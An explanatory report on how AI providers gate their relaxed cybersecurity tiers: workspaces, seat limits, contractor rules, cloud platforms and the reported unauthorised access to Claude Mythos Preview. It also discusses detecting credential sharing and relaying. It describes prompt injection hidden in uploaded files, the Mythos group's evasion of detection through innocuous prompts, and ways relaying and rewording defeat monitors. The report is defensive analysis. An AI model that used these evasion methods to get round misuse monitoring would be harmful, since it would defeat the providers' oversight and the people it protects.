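After Anthropic and OpenAI approve an organisation for a tier, they usually leave the tier off until an administrator turns it on for part of the organisation. In Anthropic's developer console, that part is a workspace other than the default one. Anthropic tells organisations to add only the people who should have the tier to that workspace, and to keep traffic from their own customers in a different one.

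This separation works best if the chatbot runs under a service account that doesn't belong to the relaxed workspace. If it uses a personal key that works in several workspaces, and the key's owner is also on the red team, one wrong header could send all its traffic to the relaxed tier.

Claude Enterprise, a plan for companies whose staff use Claude directly, relies on roles instead of workspaces. An owner creates a custom role, adds the tier to it and assigns the role to groups of employees. Anthropic's built-in roles don't include the tier, so an ordinary new employee won't get it. A company still has to be careful about whom it puts in those groups, because a trainee added to the "Security" group just to see its documents may get the tier as well.

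OpenAI controls access by role for people who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex and by project for programs that call its API, and an owner has to set up the two separately. For people, OpenAI tells the owner to turn Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and on only for the intended role. Organisations with Daybreak Red must also enforce *single sign-on*, which makes employees log in through their employer's own system. When someone leaves, the employer can then end their access by closing one account. A former employee could still use a project API key they had copied, so the employer also has to cancel the key.

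Anthropic also limits how many people in an organisation can use its two more permissive tiers, with up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access. Defense Access has no default limit. Every administrator counts towards the limit, presumably because administrators could add themselves to the workspace at any time. A company with 12 administrators therefore has room for only 13 other people in Specialized Access.

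If the company goes over the limit, Anthropic suspends the tier in every workspace until the company is back within it. A company with all 25 seats full could therefore interrupt an overnight test of a power grid by making someone in the accounts department an administrator. The rule is harsh, but it gives companies a good reason to have few administrators, which matters because a thief can do more damage with an administrator's login than with a tester's.

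Smaller teams are also less likely to have a credential exposed. If each person's credential had a 2% chance of exposure per year, cutting a team from 75 people to 25 would lower the chance of at least one exposure in a year from 78% to 40%.

However, the limit counts only the people the company has given access to. A whole department can share one tester's login, and a single tester with an agent can send more requests than the other 74 people combined. A large company might also get more than one allowance. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Console account as separate organisations, each with its own application, and doesn't explain whether they share a limit. OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't list a seat limit, though it tells companies to confirm the approved users before they start.

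Some plans can't limit a tier to particular users. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone in the organisation. If a company has 60 people on the plan and four of them work in security, the other 56 get relaxed safeguards too. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice not to give a tier to employees who don't do security work. Anthropic also tells Team customers not to serve the public from an organisation with the tier unless Anthropic has approved the product. To limit Defense Access to its four security staff, the company would need to apply through a Console or Enterprise organisation.

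### Contractors and clients

Anthropic says that a firm hired to do penetration testing should apply for its own access, rather than have its testers added to the client's workspace. In the two higher tiers, the rules on named teams and organisation-controlled devices would also keep out a contractor with a personal laptop.

These rules are hard on freelancers. A freelancer could join a client's named team and use the client's equipment, but borrowing a colleague's login would be much quicker. Hospital staff share logins for similar reasons.

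A testing firm's approval doesn't automatically cover its work for clients. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers *internal use*, meaning security work on the customer's own code, products and systems, as well as independent bug bounty research. *External use*, meaning work for the firm's clients, needs a separate application for each service or product. The firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

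Anthropic divides external use into three types:

| Type of external use | Who directs the model | What the firm's customers receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Software the firm has built | The product's results, but no raw output from the model | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
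| Unconstrained product | Possibly the firm's customers | Possibly the model's own answers | Not yet available |

In a managed service, Anthropic may know nothing about the firm's clients, but the firm's staff write each prompt and can refuse a suspicious job. For example, a criminal might claim to own a hospital's network and hire the firm to attack it. A competent firm would ask for proof of ownership before starting. Anthropic depends on the firm to make this check, and on its staff not to paste in a client's prompts and send back the answers.

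A constrained product may have no person reviewing each request. Suppose a firm sells access to a website that examines suspicious files. A customer uploads a file, the model analyses it, and the website reports whether the file is malicious and what it does. The customer never writes a prompt, but could hide instructions to the model inside the file. If the product doesn't guard against this, the customer can partly control the model.

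A product can also help an attacker while working as intended. A tool that finds flaws in uploaded code will find them for someone who plans to exploit them, and the attacker doesn't need the model's raw output to benefit. Restricting constrained products to Defense Access limits what the model will do. Anthropic can examine retained data later, but the data may show only which firm's product sent the request.

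An unconstrained product would let strangers use the relaxed tier almost as if Anthropic had approved them. The firm running the product would decide who could sign up, and if it accepted anyone with an email address, it would undo Anthropic's identity checks. If Anthropic eventually allows such products, it will probably need to set rules for how firms vet their users.

OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to Daybreak, relay requests for others, build Daybreak into a product or use it for customer-facing traffic. It refers companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, but doesn't explain that programme's terms in its Daybreak guide.

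The rules are less clear for an ordinary penetration-testing firm. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which a firm normally gets in its contract with the client. But OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, and a penetration test for a client is such a service. A firm that wants to use Daybreak for paying clients should therefore ask OpenAI first.

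Early users of OpenAI's advanced Daybreak models include the large security vendors SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, according to *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026). Ticong advises companies that run security for others to state in their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced work. These terms would help an honest provider show that it stayed within the rules. The article doesn't establish whether any vendor's customers can send their own prompts to a Daybreak model.

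### Labels for a customer's users

When a product serves many people through one credential, the provider can tell them apart only by end-user identifiers, which OpenAI calls safety identifiers. The product can create an identifier by running a user's email address through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can see that 300 suspicious requests came from one user without knowing the user's name.

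The label isn't much use to the police by itself, because they would have to ask the company that runs the product who the user is, and the company might know only an email address that anyone could have created. A plain hash also protects privacy less than it seems to. Someone who already suspects a particular address can hash it and compare the result with the label, unless the company mixes a secret value into each label. On a public chatbot with no login, the company might have to label the browser session instead, and a banned visitor could get a new label by opening a private window.

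The labels also depend on the customer's honesty, even if they are compulsory. A reseller could give 500 buyers the same label so that they look like one very busy tester, or attach a new label to each of an attacker's 300 requests. Capping the number of labels wouldn't help much, since a reseller with 75 seats could divide its buyers among 75 labels.

The provider could get more reliable information if users logged in to it directly, or if an independent login service signed a statement about each user, which a reseller couldn't fake as easily as a label. However, every user would then need an account with the provider or the login service, and many companies wouldn't want to send their customers to another company to log in. A dishonest company could also send an outsider's prompt under a real user's login.

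Labels are therefore most useful when an honest company has a few abusive users. Anthropic asks applicants with constrained products to describe who uses the product and how, but it doesn't mention labels in its list of what to prepare.

### Cloud and third-party platforms

On a cloud platform, the customer's cloud account often takes the place of a workspace. After Anthropic approves a customer, the customer turns on the tier for each linked AWS account, Google Cloud project or Microsoft subscription. The customer's cloud administrators decide which people and programs in that account can call the model. Anthropic explains how it counts seats in its own console, but not how it counts them in a cloud account. A customer can link more accounts later without applying again, so it needs to keep track of who controls each one.

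Because Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the programme's usual human review, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. These customers may have earned more trust than others, but Anthropic has also agreed to keep less information about what they do, so in effect it relies more on what it learned about them in advance.

Anthropic plans to open the programme to more Bedrock customers through *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as a system combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations will be able to store their data in cloud infrastructure they control. That should reassure a bank that doesn't want Anthropic to hold records of its unpatched flaws. But if an automated warning concerns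 the bank's own staff, investigators may need the bank's cooperation to see the evidence.

OpenAI offers both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock but still approves each customer itself. AWS does not share Bedrock prompts and answers with model providers, so OpenAI appears to control who gets access but to depend on AWS for much of the monitoring.

Google Cloud Agent Platform gives Anthropic more information if the customer's administrator turns on data sharing for each model in each location. A company that uses three models in two locations would need to do this six times for every project. Anthropic lists the setting as part of turning on the tier, but doesn't explain what happens if an administrator switches it off later.

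Customers can also get Defense Access and Red Team Access through third-party platforms, other companies' products that run on Claude. The platform gives each customer a link for connecting their account to Anthropic's application system. Anthropic can then vet the customer, but it presumably relies on the platform to match each request to the right customer. A mistake in the platform's records could give one customer's tier to another. Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access this way, which makes sense because that tier covers attacks on power grids.

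### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

Contractors can also work for the AI company itself. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April along with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

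Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised users had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where members look for information about unreleased AI models. Some of them used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that AI companies had left publicly accessible.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software for that work. According to Bloomberg, the group used this access and guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which the data breach at Mercor had revealed. Bloomberg's source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds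 that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had access when the story appeared.

The source said that the group wanted to try new models, not cause harm. Its members had sent Mythos no cybersecurity prompts and had built simple websites instead, so that Anthropic would not detect them.

This account came from one unnamed person, who demonstrated the model live for Bloomberg. The demonstration is good evidence that this person could use the model, but it can't establish what every member did with it over two weeks. The claim that nobody asked for an exploit therefore rests on the source's word.

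An Anthropic spokesperson said only that the company was investigating a report that outsiders had used the model through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm the contractor's role, the guessed location, what the group did with the model or whether it had access to other models.

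Nearly all the public detail comes from that week in April, and it leaves two important questions open. One is whether the contractor's account was supposed to have access to Mythos or only to earlier models. The other is whether the rest of the group logged in with the contractor's credential or watched the contractor use the model for them. Different controls would have helped in each case:

| Control | Probable effect, if Bloomberg's account is right |
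|---|---|
| Separate permission for each model | Would have stopped the group if the contractor had no assignment involving Mythos |
| Ending access when a job ends | Would have helped only if the contractor's access had outlasted the work |
| Logins restricted to the vendor's devices or network | Would have kept the others out, but not the contractor |
| Short-lived tokens | Little, since the contractor could keep getting new ones |
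| Phishing-resistant login | Little, since the contractor took part willingly |
| Seat limits | None, if the contractor had a seat |
| Records of who used which model | Wouldn't have prevented access, but might have ended it sooner |

Separate permission for each model looks like the most useful of these. If someone guesses a model's address, the server should still refuse them unless their account has permission to use that model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, as saying the breach "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". If so, the contractor's permissions were probably too broad. But if the contractor's job was to evaluate Mythos, even narrow permissions would have included it.

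In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler, an adviser at the security research firm, recommended stricter separation between vendors, short-lived credentials and records of which model each person used and why. The records might have been particularly useful here. A classifier that reads prompts would not flag a request to build a simple website, but records showing a contractor building websites with a restricted security model would justify a follow-up call.

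Anthropic's current rules for workspaces, seats and products wouldn't necessarily prevent a repeat, because they apply to customers, not to the vendors that help develop its models. Some of those vendors may need to use the models before release. A shorter list of Glasswing partners wouldn't have prevented the reported access either, because the person in Bloomberg's account worked for a vendor. David Lindner, the security executive who had called a leak inevitable, instead blamed the number of people with access at partner companies.

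Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had got in. The incident isn't evidence of that, but it does suggest a method that would be attractive to an intelligence agency, which would need to recruit only one evaluator at one vendor rather than forge a passport or steal a key.

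## Detecting shared use, and the limits of authentication

If an approved tester lets a friend use their account, the passport check, hardware key and short-lived token can all work as intended without stopping the friend. The provider then has to detect the sharing from account activity. This is feasible when the friend connects from another country, but very difficult when the tester types in the friend's prompts.

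### Signs of a shared credential

Suppose a tester in London shares a personal API key with a friend in Singapore. The provider may see requests from both cities within ten minutes, more simultaneous sessions than usual, or a sudden doubling of traffic. If it examines the prompts, it may also find that half concern a bank's mail server and the rest cheating in online games, or that differences in spelling and phrasing suggest two writers.

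All of these signs have innocent explanations. The tester might have switched on a VPN, started five agents at once or begun a large job for a new client. Service accounts are even harder to judge because a whole team may be allowed to use the program behind the account. Ten writing styles would be suspicious on a personal key but normal on a service account for a team of ten.

Websites already look for some of these signs. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), based on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of one online service, describes a method called *risk-based authentication*. The website compares the details of each login with the user's earlier ones and asks for further proof of identity if they differ widely. A program with an API key doesn't log in, so an AI provider would have to compare individual requests instead.

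If the friend's requests go through the company's own server, the provider loses several of these signals. A reseller's relay hides its buyers in the same way.

| Signal | Common innocent cause | What the provider sees when all traffic comes through one server |
|---|---|---|
| Distant locations | A VPN or a rented cloud server | Only the server's location |
| Simultaneous sessions | Several agents | Overlapping requests from one machine, which is normal for a server |
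| Sudden volume | A new project | The change in the total, which may be small at a large firm |
| Unrelated topics | Work for several clients | The topics, as before |
| Different writing styles | Several authorised colleagues | The styles, unless software writes the prompts |

### Telling users apart by their prompts

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how much prompts alone reveal. They imagined a middleman that strips out names, network addresses and timing before passing prompts to the provider. A provider that receives all of a company's prompts through one server is in much the same position.

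The researchers used real conversations from two collections, one of developers working with coding agents and one of people chatting with OpenAI's models. They turned each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the most recent quarter of the conversations with earlier ones by known users. They set the matching threshold so that it wrongly matched no more than 10% of the people who weren't among the known users. They then correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 known developers, but for only about 10% of the known chat users.

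The developers were probably easier to identify because there were fewer of them and each had nearly four times as many conversations. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but a developer who works on the same program for months still returns to the same subjects. Members of one security team share many subjects, so they would probably be harder to tell apart.

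The researchers also tried to group conversations by author without knowing who any of the authors were, which is closer to counting the people using a key. The grouping scored about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. This is clearly better than guessing, but a provider couldn't rely on it to tell whether a key has three users or five.

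*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) collected 20 prompts from each of 1,034 chat users. The paper's best system identified which known user had written a new prompt 64.2% of the time. Providers more often need to know whether a prompt came from the account's owner, which proved much harder. The paper's best method for that task, which relied on word choice, accepted only 16.6% of genuine users' prompts when its threshold was set to accept 1% of outsiders' prompts. A provider that applied it to single prompts would therefore challenge the rightful owner about five times out of six.

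A provider could probably do better than Patel and colleagues, who compared each outsider with every known user and kept the closest match. A provider would compare a prompt with one account's history and could wait for dozens of prompts before deciding. The study's data were also noisy because the researchers identified users by internet address, which several people may share.

Online games have a similar problem, since players sometimes pay an expert to play on their account and raise their ranking. *You Are Not My Teammate* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared the five latest matches on each of 100 League of Legends accounts with the 20 before them, using 12 measures such as choice of characters and share of the fighting. The method flagged 15 accounts, but the study can't give a false alarm rate because nobody knew which accounts were really shared. The owners of ten other accounts deliberately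 changed their style of play, and the method detected the change on eight of those accounts.

Lee and Kim point out that this method can miss long-term sharing because the second person's play becomes part of the account's normal pattern. The same would happen if a contractor had shared a tester's key since the key's first week. A provider could partly avoid this by comparing the account's activity with both its past activity and the work described in the application.

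Older research suggests that a long history makes shared accounts easier to detect. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) used only film ratings to look for Netflix accounts shared within a household. Among about 54,000 accounts with more than 500 ratings each, it identified 4,072 as shared. An approved tester may send 500 prompts in a few days, but if an agent writes most of them, they will contain little of the tester's own style.

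None of these experiments used traffic from security teams, and none measured how often people share keys to a relaxed tier.

### When most alarms are wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if few people share their credentials. Suppose a provider has approved 10,000 credentials, and holders share 100 of them against the rules. A detector that catches 90% of the shared credentials and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would miss ten shared credentials and raise 288 alarms, of which 198, or 69%, would be false.

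The result depends heavily on how common sharing is:

| Credentials that people share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Proportion of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |

These error rates are optimistic. If the detector matched Pham and colleagues' best result with developers, it would catch 75% of shared credentials and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 credentials were shared, it would raise 75 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. The comparison is rough because that experiment measured something slightly different. For nine in ten alarms to be correct while the detector still caught 90 of the 100 shared credentials, it could wrongly flag only about one honest credential in 1,000.

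Requiring two signs of sharing reduces false alarms if the signs are independent. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and examines only the 288 flagged credentials. It would flag 81 of the shared credentials and about four of the unshared ones, so 95% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, the errors often coincide. For example, a tester who starts a job at a client's office may change location, subject and volume of use on the same morning, which could trigger both checks.

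False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If the provider ran the original check weekly and its errors were independent, an honest user would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But the check would probably keep flagging the same people, such as testers who travel a lot, and never flag others.

### Responding to an alarm

About two-thirds of the 288 alarms flag honest users, so the provider should usually start with a response it can easily undo.

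| Response | Effect on the 198 honest credentials | Effect on the 90 shared ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for fresh authentication | A short delay for people, but possibly a stopped job for programs | Stops a thief who lacks the login device, but not a friend of the owner |
| Drop to the default tier | Interrupts exploit work and leaves most other work alone | Takes the relaxed safeguards away from everyone using the credential |
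| Human review | Little disruption if access continues, but a stranger reads confidential work | Can uncover the reason for the activity, but may take days |
| Revocation | Stops all work that depends on the credential | Stops everyone until somebody obtains a new credential |

Fresh authentication is a sensible first step when a person is at the keyboard. It works against a stolen browser session because the thief probably doesn't have the owner's security key. It doesn't stop a tester who is sharing access on purpose, because the tester can touch the key when asked. A program can't touch a key, and asking it to fetch a new token doesn't help if malware on the same machine can fetch one too.

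The provider should also tell the user what is happening. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) found that Google alerted the user immediately after an unusual login. Facebook showed a message about incorrect credentials whenever it refused a login, whatever the real reason. A tester who got such a message in the middle of a job might waste an hour replacing a working key.

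Dropping the credential to the default tier is probably the best automatic response to a moderately strong alarm, because it removes only the access that worries the provider. In the main example, the provider interrupts 2.2 honest users for each shared credential it restricts. This is worthwhile if restricting one shared credential prevents more than 2.2 times the harm of interrupting one honest user. If only 0.1% of credentials were shared, the ratio would be about 22. Losing the tier harms an incident response team during an attack far more than a researcher without urgent work, so the provider needs a quick way to restore access.

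Human reviewers can resolve cases that a detector can't, for example by asking the firm whether it has a new client in Singapore. If each of the 288 alarms took half an hour, one person would need 144 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. Revoking access immediately makes more sense when the evidence is much stronger than a change in behaviour, for example when a working key appears on a public website.

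### Why monitoring needs stored prompts

Reviewers and detectors that compare writing or subjects need a history of prompts, which conflicts with zero data retention. Neither company's cyber programme includes zero data retention by default.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each prompt and then discards it can't recognise the variations as one attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI explained that requests which look like ordinary research individually can reveal an attempted cyberattack when read together.

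Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some recent attempts at misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic does not say how many attempts involved such credentials.

Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, and the provider can still count requests for billing. But the provider can't compare the subjects and writing in this week's requests with those in last month's, or search old conversations after an attack to find which account produced the exploit. If all the firm's traffic also comes through one server, the provider is left with little more than the volume and timing of requests.

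Customers have good reasons to object to retention. A penetration-testing firm's prompts may describe unpatched flaws at dozens of companies, and its contracts may forbid sharing that information. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Some companies told Anthropic they would have to notify all their customers and update contracts if it stored their data. Others said only their own trained staff may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents.

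Anthropic replies that its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The exception for flagged data matters to security firms because the working exploits they especially want deleted are among the material most likely to be flagged.

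The companies have since made exceptions. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from its retention requirement after pressure from enterprises. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company may withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use those models' cyber tier without retention, but only for internal work.

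In the longer term, both companies want automated systems to look for patterns in data that their own staff can't read. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also sends the customer full alerts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI also receives the type and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

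This difference matters most when the customer is the culprit. A bank whose key has been stolen will welcome a warning, but a firm that is secretly selling access can use the same warning to tell its buyers to be more careful. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a separate signal to Anthropic like the one OpenAI receives. OpenAI can act without the customer's cooperation, but it must do so without reading the prompts. If only 31% of such signals were correct, it would often need to ask the customer for evidence, and a dishonest customer could choose which conversations to show.

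### Relaying

Even complete records may not reveal an approved user who relays prompts for someone else. Suppose a tester logs in with a hardware key from a managed laptop on the office network. A criminal sends the tester a request over a messaging app, and the tester enters it, then sends back the exploit. The provider correctly identifies the tester, the device and the network, but the criminal never connects to the provider.

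Stricter authentication wouldn't help the provider learn who had thought of a question. If the provider required the tester to touch the security key for every prompt, or to show their face on live video, it would only confirm that the tester was at the keyboard.

A careful tester can also reword each request. When Patel and colleagues used software to paraphrase prompts, their system's success at naming the author fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made little difference, but they counted a user as identified if even one conversation matched, and their method relied more on content than on exact wording. Rewording may therefore hide the criminal's style better than it hides what the criminal is asking about. The provider might notice if a tester who normally works for banks suddenly asks about a hospital's network, but the tester could have a new client.

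Written rules need to cover relaying separately from sharing a login. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), which compares providers' terms, distinguishes lending someone an account, password or token from providing the service to others. In the second case, the person running the relay may still be the only one who controls the account, so a rule that only forbids password sharing would miss it. OpenAI's Daybreak rules cover both login sharing and relaying.

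### Making credentials costly to share

Cryptographers have tried to discourage sharing by penalizing the person who shares. In *Digital Signets*, Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor (1996) considered customers who buy software, music or films and pass them on. Dwork and colleagues note that cryptography can't fully prevent this without special tamper-proof hardware, because a legitimate customer must be able to use the content and can therefore copy it.

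Their scheme leaves a dishonest customer with two unattractive ways to share content. The customer can pass on the short secret that unlocks it, which reveals something private, such as a credit card number, or distribute the unlocked content through an underground channel with about as much capacity as the legitimate one. In 1996, sending films to thousands of people would have been slow and expensive.

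Relaying corresponds to the underground channel, and relaying text takes almost no bandwidth. The average exchange on the reseller's server that Sysdig examined was 16,700 tokens, or roughly 67 kilobytes assuming four characters per token. A four-gigabyte film is about 60,000 times as large. An approved user can send a whole exploit in an ordinary chat message without revealing any secret.

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes credentials that let people prove they have permission without revealing who they are. An earlier design by Lysyanskaya et al. tied each credential to a master secret key that its owner had a reason to protect, such as one that might also open the owner's bank account. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out that not everyone has such a key.

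Their alternative was *all-or-nothing sharing*, in which anyone who lends one credential gives away all their others in the same system. It uses circular encryption. Roughly, each of the user's secret keys unlocks an encrypted copy of the next, and the last unlocks the first, so anyone who gets one key can get them all. Setting up a user's identity with one organisation took each side about 200 exponentiations, the slow calculations in this kind of cryptography, and the organisation had to store about three kilobytes per user. Today's computers could handle that easily.

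A security firm could apply the idea by using one secret for the relaxed tier, the tester's email and the payroll system, so that the tester would hesitate to lend it to a contractor. People who travel would still need a convenient way to work. *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, by Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest, presents a method that lets users create short-term keys for their own laptops but makes it unsafe to give those keys to anyone else.

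All-or-nothing sharing also makes theft worse, because an attacker who steals the secret with malware gets the payroll system too. It does little to deter sharing by someone whose secret protects nothing else of value, such as a person hired only to pass an identity check.

Newer hardware can weaken the deterrent further. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can use a secret key without revealing it to anyone, even the computer's owner. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) used one to let people lend a key for a fixed period or number of uses. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes how an owner could rent out a key under conditions enforced by software. A tester might therefore rent out access to the relaxed tier without giving access to the email and payroll accounts.

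One proposed countermeasure, *complete knowledge*, requires proof that a single person knows the key directly and can use it without restriction. That would make this kind of rental harder, but a tester who provided the proof could still type in a stranger's prompt. All these schemes punish people for revealing a secret, and a tester can relay prompts without revealing one.

### Caps, contracts and forbidden abilities

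A provider that can't prevent relaying can still limit how much one person relays. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a spending cap of $50 a day would stretch a similar attack over four days and give the provider more time to notice it. But the fastest run cost only about $50 and could fit into a single day, and the cap wouldn't affect an exploit that takes one request. The cap would also slow honest testers, so the provider would need to raise it for large jobs.

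Contracts deter relaying by giving the customer something to lose. Suppose a firm would lose $200,000 in business if the provider removed it from the programme, and it has a 1% chance of getting caught relaying for a client. The expected loss is $2,000, so relaying is worth the risk only if the client pays more than that. Liability for the damage can make the potential loss much larger if the firm has assets. Removal is a stronger deterrent when the provider knows who is behind the firm and can recognise them if they apply again.

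The penalty for relaying answers may fall on someone other than the person who relayed them. If an employee secretly sells answers, the employee keeps the money and the employer loses its access, so the employer has a strong reason to keep its own records and discipline staff who break the rules. The employer also knows who its clients are, so it can spot a request about a hospital that isn't one of them more easily than the provider can.

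Providers could catch some sellers by posing as buyers. An investigator would pay for access, send a prompt containing an unusual phrase and look for the phrase in the provider's traffic. Under zero data retention, an automated system would have to check prompts for the phrase as they arrive. This method could expose a relay that forwards prompts unchanged, but a tester who rewrites them by hand might go undetected. It also wouldn't find someone who deals only with trusted friends.

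The provider can refuse everyone access to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already prohibit some activities in every tier, and if the model reliably refuses to help with them, approved users have no such help to pass on to others. But refusing everyone also hinders defenders. A company that wants to test whether its own website can survive a denial-of-service attack may get the same refusal as someone planning one.
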